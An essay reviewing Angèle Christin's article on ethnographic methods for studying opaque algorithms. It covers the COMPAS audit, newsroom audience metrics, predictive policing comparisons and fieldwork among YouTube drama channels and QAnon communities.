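# Angèle Christin's "The Ethnographer and the Algorithm" and the ethnographic study of algorithms

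## The black box problem and Christin's answer to it

Angèle Christin's *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (2020), published in the journal *Theory and Society*, is about how social scientists can study software whose workings they cannot inspect. Christin is a sociologist who trained in Paris and at Princeton and works in Stanford University's communication department. She has done fieldwork in newsrooms, in criminal justice and among social media creators. In *Four Questions for Angèle Christin*, she told Park that she usually calls herself an ethnographer of work and technology.

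Ethnography is the study of people through prolonged observation, participation and interviews. Ethnographers usually start with a loose question and revise it as they collect field notes. Christin defines an algorithm as a sequence of logical operations that tells a computer, step by step, how to act on data. In practice, this means a software program, which could be anything from a click counter on a news site to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Many scholars prefer the term "algorithmic systems", which covers the software together with the people, organisations and data that make it work.

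### Four kinds of opacity

Writers often call such software a black box, a device that outsiders know only by its inputs and outputs. Christin takes three reasons for this opacity from the researcher Jenna Burrell's 2016 work and adds a fourth.

The most obvious form of opacity is secrecy. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. When reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated it for *Machine Bias*, the company behind it, Northpointe (later Equivant), told them the basics of the formula, including that education and employment count towards the score, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

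Even if Northpointe had published everything, most defendants and most of their lawyers could not have read the code. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy, and more disclosure would not fix it.

Machine-learning programs are hard to understand even for trained programmers. A program that learns from examples builds its own way of sorting cases, in Burrell's words, "without regard for human comprehension". Nobody writes the rule that a face-analysis network uses to tell a man's face from a woman's. Training sets a great many numerical weights, and an expert who reads them all will still not find a rule. This is the one kind of opacity that computer scientists have since worked on directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now extract candidate features from inside neural networks and test them by intervening on the network. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a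 demanding standard, that a real explanation must predict new cases and survive such interventions, and warns that a plausible written rationale may not match the underlying computation.

Christin adds size as a reason algorithms are opaque. Google's services, for example, run on more than two billion lines of code, so even the programmers often cannot tell which part of the system produced a given decision. Her point holds even though that count covers nearly all of the company's shared codebase, not any single algorithm.

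These obstacles call for different remedies. A court order, for example, could end secrecy without removing the other three. The obstacles matter in practice because algorithms work from historical data, which reflects past discrimination, and a person who cannot find out how a decision was made has little chance of contesting it.

### What audits can count

Christin sorts the existing ways round the problem into algorithmic audits, cultural and historical critique, and ethnography. Audits use statistics or experiments to test an algorithm's outputs, often for discrimination. Some auditors adapt older field experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious job applications. Online, they may set up fake user accounts, scrape results in bulk or recruit volunteers to record what they see. Others obtain records and analyse them statistically.

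The COMPAS investigation was of that last sort, and its details show what the method is good for. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases, more than 10,000 people, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, and any score above "low" counted as higher risk. For the 7,214 people with two full years of follow-up, the results for black and white defendants were these:

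| | Scored low | Scored higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black, not rearrested | 990 | 805 |
| Black, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, rearrested | 461 | 505 |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of black defendants (805 out of 1,795) had received higher-risk scores, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received low scores, compared with 28% of black defendants.

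Northpointe replied that the test sorted both groups correctly at roughly the same rate. The same table supports this, since 63% of the black defendants with a higher-risk score were arrested again, compared with 59% of the white defendants. Both claims can be true because the two sides divided by different totals, and because more of the black defendants in the data were arrested again (51% against 39%). When a higher-risk score means about the same thing for two groups, the group with more rearrests will tend to get more such scores, and some of them will go to people who never reoffend. ProPublica answered that the judge who uses the score cares about accuracy, but a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal sees the matter differently.

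*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate in the dataset. Correcting the error lowers that rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also affects the 63% and 59% above. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that made the investigation famous remains.

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) had to assemble their own set of faces with a better balance of skin types. They ran it through three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

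Fieldwork can't produce numbers like these. An ethnographer could spend a year in a Broward County courtroom watching judges handle hundreds of scores and not learn that the false positive rate for one group was nearly double the rate for another. That pattern appears only across thousands of cases followed for two years. An audit also doesn't require access to the code, so secrecy did not stop ProPublica.

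But the table does not record whether any judge read or believed the score. It also relies on arrest records as they stand, and ProPublica itself cites researchers who suspected that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of reoffending. Christin also reports the criticism that audits invite technical fixes for political problems, and the anthropologist Nick Seaver's criticism that they help keep algorithms black boxes by treating their insides as unknowable.

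### Critique and fieldwork

Scholars in the critical tradition place algorithms in a longer history. They study industry publications, advertising, press coverage and product design. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) uses the term "the New Jim Code" to connect present-day software to the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the United States. One of Benjamin's cases is Beauty AI, a beauty contest judged by AI that drew 6,000 entries from 100 countries. Only one of its 44 finalists had visibly dark skin. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) starts with a Google search for "black girls" that returned sexually explicit pages near the top, unlike a search for "white girls".

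Noble's pair of searches resembles a very small audit. The critical tradition adds that the result is unsurprising, because it repeats old beliefs about black women that were already on the web. Other writers in this tradition treat online tracking as a continuation of older surveillance, or fitness apps as another arena for status competition. Christin's reservation about this work is that it is very general. Readers learn how search engines fit into a history of racial domination, but not much about what happened in the office where somebody tuned the ranking or how a particular group of users interpreted the results.

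Ethnographers go to those places. Where people build algorithms, they have found engineers under pressure from venture capital to make products that grow quickly. This pressure encourages companies to oversell what the software can do and to hide the workers who do part of the work, such as labeling data and moderating content. Among people who use the outputs or are affected by them, researchers have interviewed drivers and care workers who get their jobs through apps and resent not knowing how the apps assign work. Users form their own theories of what the software rewards. Video creators trade tips about it, a practice the researcher Sophie Bishop calls "algorithmic gossip".

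Christin acknowledges a gap in this research, which is mostly about the people around the algorithm and rarely about the algorithm itself. Fieldworkers can only study what somebody lets them see, and a company that keeps its code secret will probably restrict access to its engineers too. Opacity therefore hinders ethnography as well, and if ethnographers accept the black box as a description of the problem, their methods seem unsuited to it.

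### From black boxes to enrollment

Christin responds by questioning the description of algorithms as black boxes. She starts with the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour, who sees a black box as something people make. While a machine or a scientific claim is new, its makers argue over every part. Once it works reliably, everyone stops looking inside and attends only to inputs and outputs. Paradoxically, Latour writes, "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become". He therefore advises researchers to go where the work is being done before the box closes, and to trace the people and things that had to come together for it to close.

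Latour's sense of "black box" fits a search engine that nobody thinks about better than it fits COMPAS, which was the subject of a loud public dispute but whose calculations stayed hidden because a company owned them. Latour explains why people stop examining algorithms, whereas Burrell's list explains why they would fail to understand them if they tried, and these two problems need different solutions.

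Christin takes her method of tracing how people and things come together from Latour's colleague Michel Callon, who called the process enrollment. Callon (1986) developed the idea in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, a study of scallop farming in Brittany. By the early 1970s, fishing, starfish and hard winters had nearly wiped out the scallops at Brest, and the catch in nearby St. Brieuc Bay was shrinking. Three marine researchers had returned from Japan with a farming technique in which larvae anchor themselves inside netted collectors hung in the sea, protected from predators and dredges, and the young scallops later go down to the seabed to grow. Nobody knew whether the larvae of the French species would also anchor themselves.

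The researchers first tried to make that question matter to everyone. Fishermen who wanted a long-term living and scientists who wanted to know more about a neglected animal would all have to go through the researchers' experiment. The researchers then tried to hold each party to its role, using collectors for the larvae, graphs of the declining stock for the fishermen's representatives, and conference papers for the scientists. Callon calls it enrollment when this works and each party accepts the role it is offered. Enrollment involves "multilateral negotiations, trials of strength and tricks". The larvae anchored better where the tidal currents were weak, came loose when anything disturbed the lines, and developed slowly on collectors made of straw or broom. The scientific colleagues accepted about a hundred anchored larvae as proof, provided that the researchers credited earlier work.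 The fishermen's delegates agreed without discussion.

But in the following years the collectors stayed empty. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen went into the protected area and took the scallops that had grown from the first batch, despite what their delegates had promised. Colleagues and funders began to have doubts.

In Christin's retelling, the fishermen are reluctant at first and the biologists persuade them. In Callon's original, the fishermen's delegates needed no persuading. The trouble came from the men they spoke for, just as a hundred cooperative larvae turned out to be poor representatives of the scallops in the bay. Similarly, a county that buys risk-score software has the consent of whoever signed the contract, but someone has to observe the judges to find out whether they will use it.

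Callon deliberately describes larvae and fishermen in the same vocabulary. A sceptic will object that larvae do not negotiate, but Callon claims only that the vocabulary is a choice, "no more, but no less valid, than any other", and that it stops the analyst from deciding in advance that either nature or society explains the outcome. This does little harm in a study of scallops, but treating software as a party to the negotiation can make it easy to forget who owns the software. Christin, for example, writes near the end of her article that "algorithms want to know more about us", when it is the companies running the platforms that want to know more.

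Latour and Callon's approach, actor-network theory, had already entered the debate over transparency. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2016 that an algorithmic system is an assemblage of code, data, people and other things, so revealing the code would show only part of it. They also distinguished seeing such a network from understanding it, and asked, in a passage Christin quotes, "what kind of claims can be made to understand an actor-network".

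Christin responds by combining ethnography with enrollment. The researcher follows how people, institutions and software draw one another in over time, and describes the process in detail. She adopts Latour's strong claim that "the explanation emerges once the description is saturated". A very full description of one courthouse would explain much of what happened there, but it would not by itself show what a different risk score would have done in the same building. Her three practical strategies, which she calls refraction, comparison and triangulation, are meant to make the programme workable. Comparison most directly addresses the limits of describing a single case.

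Enrollment has two meanings in the article. The first is the kind Callon studied, which happens in the field, as when editors fit traffic software into the way they run a newsroom or judges fit a risk score into the way they run a hearing. The second happens in the research, as when a sociologist enrolls a video platform's algorithm by using its recommendations to find interviewees. Christin wants researchers to think about both together, since the sociologist is then part of the same system as the people she is studying and has no privileged place outside it.

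Christin repeatedly uses the verb "bypass", which is accurate because these methods do not open the black box. After a year of such fieldwork in a Florida court, a researcher would know who consults the COMPAS score, who ignores it and what each of them thinks it measures, but Northpointe's calculations would be as secret as before. A defendant would still need the formula to find out why she scored an eight and not a four, and a lawyer would still need ProPublica's table to prove a disparity.

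## Refraction and comparison: studying algorithms through the organisations that use them

Algorithmic refraction, the first of Christin's strategies, takes its name from physics. Light changes direction when it passes from one medium into another, which is why a straight straw looks bent in a glass of water. Christin argues that an algorithm changes in a similar way when it enters an existing workplace, and that an ethnographer can study this change without seeing the code.

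Christin uses the image of refraction in two ways. In the first, the software is the light and the organisation is the water that bends it, as when newsroom staff adapt a traffic counter to their own purposes. In the second, the algorithm is a prism and the organisation is the light, so introducing the software makes old priorities and quarrels easier to see. Christin wants researchers to look for both, but the first is a finding about how people use the software and the second is about the organisation itself.

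### How refraction works in practice

Christin's definition of refraction implies a procedure, though she doesn't spell it out. To see a change, an ethnographer first has to know who gave the orders before the tool arrived, what counted as good work and whom the staff were trying to impress. As the tool comes in, they record who wanted it, who has it on their screen and who is responsible for its numbers. Later, they check whether any of the earlier arrangements have changed. Christin expects changes at several levels, from single conversations up to relations between competing organisations.

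Suppose a county bought a risk score, and prosecutors began to quote it in hearings while judges ignored it. An ethnographer would have a finding about refraction if they could show how the older division of work between prosecutors and judges led to this difference. The county's purchase of the score would not be such a finding by itself.

Christin credits two precedents. In 1986, Stephen Barley described technology as "an occasion for structuring" after watching two hospital radiology departments adopt identical CT scanners and end up organised differently. Wanda Orlikowski's 2007 work on "sociomaterial practices" treats what people do at work as inseparable from the tools they use. The only novelty Christin claims is in applying this approach systematically to algorithms.

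### The same click counter in New York and Paris

Her worked example is audience analytics, the software that shows a news site's staff how many people are reading each article, for how long and where they came from. Print journalists had mostly ignored their readers. *Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020) cites studies of print newsrooms where staff dismissed most letters to the editor as "insane" and cared far more about what colleagues and superiors thought.

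Between 2011 and 2015, Christin spent more than 500 hours observing eight web newsrooms in New York and Paris, and interviewed 101 journalists, editors and other staff. (Earlier accounts of the project give fewer newsrooms, six in 2014 and five in 2017.) In a post for LSE (2015), she describes shadowing journalists through the day, following their exchanges on Twitter and interviewing them repeatedly about their careers. Analytics software was already on the market when she started; Chartbeat, one of the most popular programs, dates from 2009. For much of the period before newsrooms used analytics, she therefore relied on emails, archives and interviews with current and former staff.

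Christin's 2018 article "Counting Clicks", in the *American Journal of Sociology*, and her 2020 book *Metrics at Work* focus on two of these newsrooms, which she calls The Notebook (in New York) and LaPlace (in Paris). American news sites depend on advertising, while the French state subsidises the press heavily, so one would expect French journalists to care less about traffic.

Christin found that editors relied more on traffic numbers at The Notebook, while writers paid more attention to them at LaPlace. Editors at The Notebook set traffic goals and based decisions on the numbers, but staff writers paid them less attention and did not let them affect how they saw themselves as journalists. At LaPlace, editors were uneasy about the numbers and sometimes called heavy reliance on them a threat to journalistic integrity, but writers watched their own figures closely. According to The Society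 Pages, some said that a high or low number affected their mood at work or their reporting decisions.

Christin said in Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018) that the click-counting software was "exactly the same" in both countries, so a more intrusive tool in one newsroom can't explain the differences between them. Journalists in the two countries interpreted clicks differently. American journalists treated traffic as a technical game, separate from their professional identity. French journalists saw it as market pressure, but also as a sign of their influence on public debate.

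In the 2020 article, Christin contrasts newsrooms that condemned "vanity metrics" with newsrooms that welcomed traffic as democratic feedback. These attitudes do not divide neatly by country, since Christin and Petre found the democratic argument in American newsrooms too. A 2014 internal report at the *New York Times*, for example, argued that journalists and the business staff who studied readers had a "shared mission" of serving those readers.

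Even within one newsroom, editors could value clicks differently depending on the article. A managing editor at a New York web magazine was delighted by the traffic to a 10,000-word essay and called it "the best-case scenario". The magazine's homepage editor would not give the top spot to its very popular advice column, reasoning that nobody needed to read it to become an informed citizen.

Newsrooms kept changing after metrics arrived, and so did the software. Many journalists were hostile to metrics at first but grew used to them over the 2010s, partly because companies adapted their products to journalists' objections. Chartbeat left pageviews off its real-time dashboard and promoted measures of reading time, which journalists found easier to reconcile with quality. The *Guardian* built its own analytics tool, Ophan, in 2012, and stressed that everyone on the team had an editorial background.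 The *Times* followed in 2016 with a tool that used the paper's own typeface. Christin and Petre note that neither tool did much that commercial programs didn't. This is the most literal case of refraction in the newsroom material, because the newsrooms' objections changed what the software displayed and who built it.

### What shaped the response

Christin names three factors that affected how newsrooms interpreted their traffic numbers. One is the division of labour between editors and journalists, which partly determines who is responsible for traffic. At The Notebook, authority was centralised and roles were clear, so writers could leave traffic to their editors. At LaPlace, the hierarchy was loose, and each journalist had to work out what counted as good performance. Stiglich's *Book Review* (2021) explains the book's terms for this difference. Power in New York was "bureaucratic" and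 relied on rules and boundaries, while power in Paris was "disciplinary" and relied on people monitoring themselves.

A publication with more symbolic capital, roughly prestige among its peers, is also better placed to protect ambitious work from pressure from metrics. For several years the *Times* restricted reporters' access to metrics, and editors shared figures with them when they wanted to praise a story. In *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (2014), Christin found the most conflicted reactions at publications with high ambitions and shaky finances. Writers there criticised the chase for clicks but still took online success as a sign of professional worth.

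The last factor is how journalists picture their audience. According to Møller Hartley's review *Angèle Christin* (2020), staff in New York saw the public as a commodity, split into segments and largely irrelevant, while staff in Paris saw it as both a commodity and a body of citizens. Christin calls these pictures "algorithmic publics", meaning the audience as journalists know it through the software. In *To Tango or to Disentangle?*, Mwesigwa, DeVeaux and Vaghela (2026) borrow the term, but not Christin's method, for a list of several names for publics that technology helps to form.

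The main comparison can't show how much each factor contributed, because it covers only two newsrooms, The Notebook and LaPlace, which differ on all three factors and are in different countries. Christin told Park that the differences come from the history of journalism in each country and from the culture of each newsroom, but her design can't separate these two influences.

Comparisons within each newsroom provide better evidence because country and employer stay the same. According to Stiglich, journalists in less "serious" sections or without standard contracts had to rely on metrics to prove the worth of their work. Colleagues with stable positions in prestigious sections were more likely to dismiss the numbers as commercial. Nationality cannot explain this difference, but it fits the idea that journalists' standing affects how they treat metrics.

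Christin had to observe some of this directly, because interviews alone would have been misleading. Many writers told her that they did not care about page views, yet they almost always checked whether they were on the "top ten" most-read list. Others resisted pressure from editors with tricks such as writing one piece of clickbait every five articles to "reset the scale".

A researcher who looks for the ways a workplace shapes the use of a tool will tend to find the workplace's influence rather than the tool's. Møller Hartley makes a version of this objection, writing that the book's analysis "indicates path dependency more than change", and also asks how the differences affected the journalism readers got. But Christin also found evidence of uniform change. By 2014 she reported that editors at every site used real-time numbers to decide where to place articles on the homepage and to make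 headlines more appealing. Changes that occur in every newsroom, whatever its culture, are more likely to be effects of the software, although competition for the same advertising could also have produced them.

### From one setting to several

Algorithmic comparison, Christin's second strategy, uses similarities and differences between cases to find out what is specific to each algorithm. It needs at least two organisations, whereas refraction can work with one.

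Christin's model is Karin Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), based on fieldwork in a molecular biology laboratory and a high-energy physics laboratory. Knorr Cetina found that the two differed in the role of empirical data in producing knowledge, how people related to one another and how they handled authorship. An observer who had seen only one might have assumed that science in general worked the same way.

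For algorithms, the main example is *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2020), in which Sarah Brayne and Christin compared a police department with a criminal court. Brayne had studied Los Angeles police officers who used the predictive program PredPol, and Christin had studied prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial risk score, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes.

Both groups feared that the software would let managers watch them more closely, make their skills less valuable and perhaps replace them. Both resisted it by foot-dragging and obscuring data. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive software moves professionals' discretion to parts of the organisation where it is harder to see and to hold to account, rather than removing it.

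The differences, as Christin reports them in the 2020 article, were these:

| | Police | Criminal courts |
|---|---|---|
| What the software predicts | Places and people likely to be involved in crime | Whether a defendant will reoffend |
| Main function | Dragnet: gathers, stores and mines data, including data on officers | Triage: sorts defendants into risk categories and matches them with jail or rehabilitation |
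| How opaque users find it | Not particularly | Often deeply mysterious |
| Organisation | Highly hierarchical | More fragmented, especially where voters elect judges |
| Implementation | Stricter | Looser |

"Stricter" is relative, since the police also dragged their feet. *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing*, a study of district officers and crime-prevention officers, supports earlier findings that officers' discretion still affects their daily use of crime predictions. The table therefore describes a difference of degree between two groups of professionals who both kept some discretion.

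### Whether comparison reaches the code

Christin concludes from this study that comparison can shed light on algorithms' "inner workings, regardless of how opaque and proprietary they are", but the evidence does not support a claim that strong.

In the row on opacity, Christin adds the qualification "at least according to the policemen and legal professionals who use them". An officer may find a program straightforward because its predictions are easy to read, even if its calculations are as secret as those of COMPAS. So the row records how puzzled the users are. Christin comes close to conceding this when she connects the comparison to Barbara Kiviat's "causal theorizing", meaning lay people's explanations of why an algorithm classifies as it does. These explanations have consequences, since a judge who distrusts a score may ignore it, but they can be wrong about the score.

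The contrast between dragnet and triage is closer to the software itself. A program that keeps accumulating data is a different kind of program from one that sorts people into categories. A fieldworker can learn this by watching the inputs and outputs, but those are visible even when the program is a black box.

The comparison also has a design problem, because the two cases differ in every row of the table. If officers follow predictions more closely than judges follow scores, the reason could be the software, the chain of command or the independence of elected judges. Christin argues that the organisations amplify existing differences between the tools. This is plausible, but the study includes no risk score in a hierarchical organisation and no crime prediction in a fragmented one, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to the tool.

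The newsroom study avoided this problem by holding the software constant, but that meant it could reveal a lot about newsrooms and much less about what was distinctive in the software. To learn about the software, a researcher would compare two algorithms inside one organisation. Suitable cases seem to exist, since Christin mentions that police use some programs that target places and others that target people, and that courts typically use several risk-assessment tools. If the same officers under the same commanders obeyed one program and ignored another, the chain of command could not fully explain the difference.

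This problem affects findings of similarity less. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin compared her web newsrooms with four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. The tools and organisations differ even more than in the police study, but she found similar responses to the tools. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), managers in both fields liked to present their organisations as data-driven, while many staff avoided relying on the tools. One writer found looking at the traffic figures "kind of stressful". A former prosecutor said of risk scores that "the output is only as good as the input".

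Click counters and risk scores have little in common technically, so their code probably doesn't explain why people avoided both. More likely, professionals in both fields felt that a number was intruding on their judgement. This can be only part of the explanation, because not everyone avoided these tools, as the writers at LaPlace show.

Avoidance also changes how an algorithm affects the people it scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a risk instrument whose potential harms and benefits both shrank because judges systematically departed from its recommendations. An auditor who assumed the judges had followed the instrument would have overstated both.

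## Triangulation: using algorithms to do the fieldwork

In social science, triangulation means studying one subject with several methods or kinds of material, so that comparing them may reveal an error in one. For example, a researcher might check what police officers say in an interview against what they do on a shift. The term comes from surveyors, who locate a distant point by measuring angles to it from two places they have already mapped.

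In Christin's third and narrower strategy, algorithmic triangulation, the ethnographer uses algorithms, such as a video platform's recommendations, to gather field material and to work on three old problems of fieldwork: saturation (knowing when to stop), positionality (how the researcher's identity and views shape the data) and disengagement (leaving the field). One list of the strategies, partway through the article, calls this one "algorithmic saturation", apparently by mistake, since the term is "triangulation" everywhere else. Ordinary triangulation is convincing because its sources are independent of one another, but Christin's version does not require this.

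### Three problems of fieldwork

Once ethnographers have settled on a research question through rounds of fieldwork and reading, they turn to theoretical sampling, in which they look for people and cases that differ as much as possible on the point of interest. If they see the same situations and hear the same things even in these cases, the fieldwork has reached saturation and it may be time to stop. Christin suggests that researchers at the sampling stage enter their key terms and names into a platform and study the results to widen the field and find variation.

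Positionality matters in fieldwork because people respond to a researcher's gender, race, class and age. Two ethnographers with the same question will get different access and collect different data, and their values will affect what they notice. Researchers usually address this by making these influences explicit. The sociologist Mitchell Duneier proposed an "ethnographic trial", in which researchers imagine how the people who refused to talk to them would react to the finished analysis. Christin thinks algorithmic systems can also show researchers where they stand in the network they are studying.

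David Snow gave the classic account of disengagement in 1980. Ethnographers who came back from long stays in remote communities felt alienated at home and guilty towards the people who had helped them. These feelings affected what they wrote and how they shared it. Social media changes the problem because researchers and the people they studied can keep seeing each other's posts for years.

Christin acknowledges that earlier ethnographers of online groups and virtual worlds did similar things. What she adds is the explicit attention to algorithms.

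### Among the drama channels

Christin's example is her study, with Rebecca Lewis, of YouTube "drama" or "tea" channels, which make popular videos about the feuds and scandals of YouTube celebrities. Their paper, "The Drama of Metrics", is about status and hierarchy among the people who run these channels.

They began on forums where fans discuss YouTube drama, including a Reddit forum about beauty YouTubers. They watched the creators' videos and followed them on YouTube, Instagram and Twitter. They then used the platforms' recommendations to find more creators, contacting every relevant one who appeared under YouTube's "Recommended", Twitter's "Who to Follow" and Instagram's "Recommended for You".

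Drama creators also made videos about their quarrels with one another, so Christin and Lewis began to follow these quarrels and archive screenshots of them. They copied this method from the creators, who had said in interviews that they tracked celebrities with automatic alerts and collected "receipts", meaning screenshots of compromising posts.

The creators were studying the researchers too. They compared notes on the interviews in private messages and group chats, and some asked their contacts about the researchers before agreeing to talk. Several times, creators accidentally sent Christin and Lewis Twitter messages meant for each other. At the end of one interview, a creator revealed that they had recorded it and asked to post the recording on their channel. The researchers later realised that this creator was trying to distract the drama community from a racism scandal. Christin concluded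 that people who half-jokingly called themselves the "succubus of the internet" could gain legitimacy from two researchers at a prestigious university, whose profiles anyone could check.

After the first wave of interviews, Christin writes, "there was no disengagement". The creators kept sending receipts, perhaps hoping to use the researchers in their feuds, and some reacted to the researchers' own posts. Notifications about new quarrels kept changing how Christin and Lewis understood the community.

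Algorithms helped with only part of this fieldwork. The researchers found some interviewees through recommendations and stayed in touch through notifications. But the most revealing evidence about the researchers' position came from misdirected messages and a secret recording, which did not involve ranking or recommendation. Researchers can get similar evidence without a platform. *What is ethnographic about digital ethnography?* (Forberg and Schilt, 2023) describes Schilt's fieldwork in support groups for people who had had weight-loss surgery. When she missed a meeting, a member emailed her a funny story about it, and she took this as a sign that the group had come to expect her.

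The misdirected messages also raise a question of consent that Christin's article doesn't discuss. Their senders had agreed to be interviewed but had not chosen to show the researchers what they said in private.

### When a feed repeats itself

Theoretical sampling calls for people who differ from those the researcher has already met, but recommendation systems often suggest accounts similar to the ones a user already follows. The researcher may therefore start to encounter the same names and stories because of the ranking, and miss creators with quite different experiences.

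Suppose a platform's recommendations lead to forty creators and then produce no new names. A search through old forum threads also finds forty, but only ten of them are on the first list, so the recommendations stopped producing new names while at least thirty creators were still missing.

This matters especially for a study of status. Platform algorithms affect drama creators' visibility and income, so creators who rank poorly are probably harder to find through recommendations, and they may have the most to say about hierarchy. Starting from forums gave Christin and Lewis some protection against missing them. The recommendations were also part of their subject, since viewers and creators find channels through them. A recommended list is decent evidence of who is prominent in a community, but it can't be relied on to include everyone.

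A project on QAnon shows how much the answer can depend on the platform. QAnon is a far-right American conspiracy theory whose followers believe that an anonymous insider is revealing Donald Trump's plans to overthrow a Satanic cabal. *Algorithmic Ethnography*, an online guide from mid-2020, describes a researcher who set up a $50 smartphone with new accounts and used it only for this project. By the time the guide was written, he had followed more than 800 QAnon accounts and watched or listened to over 100 hours of QAnon videos and audio.

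The first nine videos in his TikTok feed all matched the movement's themes. YouTube showed a mixture ranging from Fox News to sports, and Google's news feed remained mostly mainstream and local. Depending on which platform they relied on, a researcher might have thought that the field was saturated, as on TikTok, or that the work had hardly begun, as on Google.

A large number of matching answers doesn't solve the problem either. The guide reproduces a popular QAnon account's poll of nearly 17,000 people, in which almost 78% said they had voted for Trump in 2016 and 2% for Hillary Clinton. The poll reached only people who followed that account or saw its posts. New material can also become scarce for reasons unrelated to saturation. When Twitter banned QAnon, the number of QAnon tweets the researcher could find fell nearly twentyfold.

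The guide suggests that researchers check their findings by asking the people they study for screenshots of their feeds, and by repeating the exercise with other accounts to see how far the results depend on age, gender, location or early choices. Its author had not yet asked for screenshots, because QAnon followers were slow to trust him.

Finding people by several routes would also help. *Latency and Crisis*, a study of mutual aid groups in Philadelphia during the pandemic, used Instagram's recommendations, media coverage, the groups' tags for one another and the author's earlier knowledge of the city's activists. In the drama study, interviewers could have asked each creator to name someone the platforms never suggest. If people found this way also had nothing new to add, a claim of saturation would be much stronger.

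Researchers need data from many people's browsing or feeds to learn what the wider public sees, which none of these checks shows. *The Private Life of QAnon* (Moore, Dahlke and colleagues, 2024) examines this wider exposure through a mixed-methods study of Americans' encounters with QAnon content on the web.

### Forberg's phone and the test of presence

The pandemic closed many physical field sites in 2020 and sent researchers online. That October, Christin's *Algorithmic ethnography, during and after COVID-19* (2020) offered a toolkit for "the ethnographic study of how computational systems structure online activities". This definition is narrower than the practice in her longer article, which also covers newsrooms and courtrooms. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite the essay in their 2026 paper on public ethnography.

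The QAnon guide was already using the name "algorithmic ethnography" that summer for the study of "immersive, algorithmically-driven online experiences". The phrase is also in the subtitle of Peter Forberg's *From the Fringe to the Fore* (2022). The shared name is weak evidence of influence, since the guide and Christin's two pieces appeared within a few months of each other.

Forberg followed QAnon communities for four months on a new smartphone and tracked how his activity changed the phone's app recommendations, newsfeeds and notifications. He also interviewed followers by text and audio and analysed Twitter data in bulk. He found that followers deliberately manipulated algorithms and sometimes benefited from them by accident, and that both the manipulation and the accidents helped QAnon spread beyond its own circles. Christin and Lewis used recommendations mainly to find people, whereas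 Forberg treated the feed as evidence of how a movement grows.

He began with anonymous accounts, which were normal in QAnon forums, and used an identifiable account whenever he wanted to message followers or join private groups. After a few weeks, he gave up anonymity altogether. Forberg and Schilt later described the first phase as "akin to a content analysis of a living archive". He learned how the platforms worked within the movement, but much less about what believing in QAnon was like for its followers. Interviews often showed how misleading their online personas were.

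Their general argument depends on this difference. They say research is ethnographic when the researcher spends an extended period among people, in person or through a screen, and gathers data through relationships with them. Analysing posts, scraping data or auditing an algorithm isn't ethnography by itself, though it may be excellent research.

They illustrate this with two studies of white supremacists. Aaron Panofsky and Joan Donovan analysed forum threads in which users discussed their genetic ancestry tests. The threads showed how users argued about unwelcome results, but not how they had come to their beliefs. Kathleen Blee spent years attending meetings of racist groups and recording women's life histories, so she could say how the women joined and why some left.

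The drama study passes this test because of its interviews and long contact with creators. A researcher who only trained a feed and read it would fail, no matter how closely the feed resembled a follower's.

Forberg and Schilt also complain of "buzzword ethnography", a phrase they take from Crystal Abidin and Gabriele de Seta. They apply it to "interface ethnography", "hashtag ethnography" and "appnography", labels for narrow uses that can become obsolete in less than five years as technology changes. They do not apply it to "algorithmic ethnography", a term in the subtitle of Forberg's own study, and they do not cite Christin.

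Their related objection to studies in which "technologies rather than people become the subjects" could still apply to some work under that name. Christin's strategy is not tied to one platform, although her example depends on features that a company could remove at any time. New labels have continued to appear. *Feedwork* proposes its title as the name for ethnography on social media feeds, and *Research Personas of Mis-/Disinformation* (2026) uses platforms' personalisation as a research tool, partly because companies have restricted researchers' access to data.

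### Harassment and amplification

Researchers who stay visible to the people they study can put themselves in danger. Christin notes that members of the hacker collective Anonymous reacted badly to Gabriella Coleman's book about them, and that people on the YouTube "alt-right" reacted the same way to a 2018 report by Lewis. Such reactions can turn into death threats or doxing, which means publishing someone's private details. Christin asks how universities can protect their researchers but does not give an answer.

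Before Forberg put his name on his profile, he checked what strangers could find about him and prepared for a backlash. QAnon followers looked him up and posted that his thesis adviser was a gender theorist. Many blocked him. Some sent angry messages, though a few of these people later agreed to an interview. Forberg and Schilt point out that his profile picture showed a white man, which let some followers assume he was an ally. A researcher from a group that QAnon followers despised could have faced more abuse and had less access, so a researcher's positionality affects how dangerous this method is as well as what data it produces.

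This kind of fieldwork can also harm the people studied and the public. To train a feed, researchers have to like posts, follow accounts and watch videos, and platforms use these signals to decide what to show other people. Forberg and Schilt warn that liking a QAnon post may spread it further and earn money for the person who posted it. The fieldwork for the QAnon guide involved liking about 600 tweets. One person's likes probably make little difference, but this is still a drawback of using recommendation systems for fieldwork, and Christin's article leaves it out. Following accounts without liking posts, where the platform allows it, would reduce the risk, though the feed would adapt more slowly.

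### Chatbots as informants

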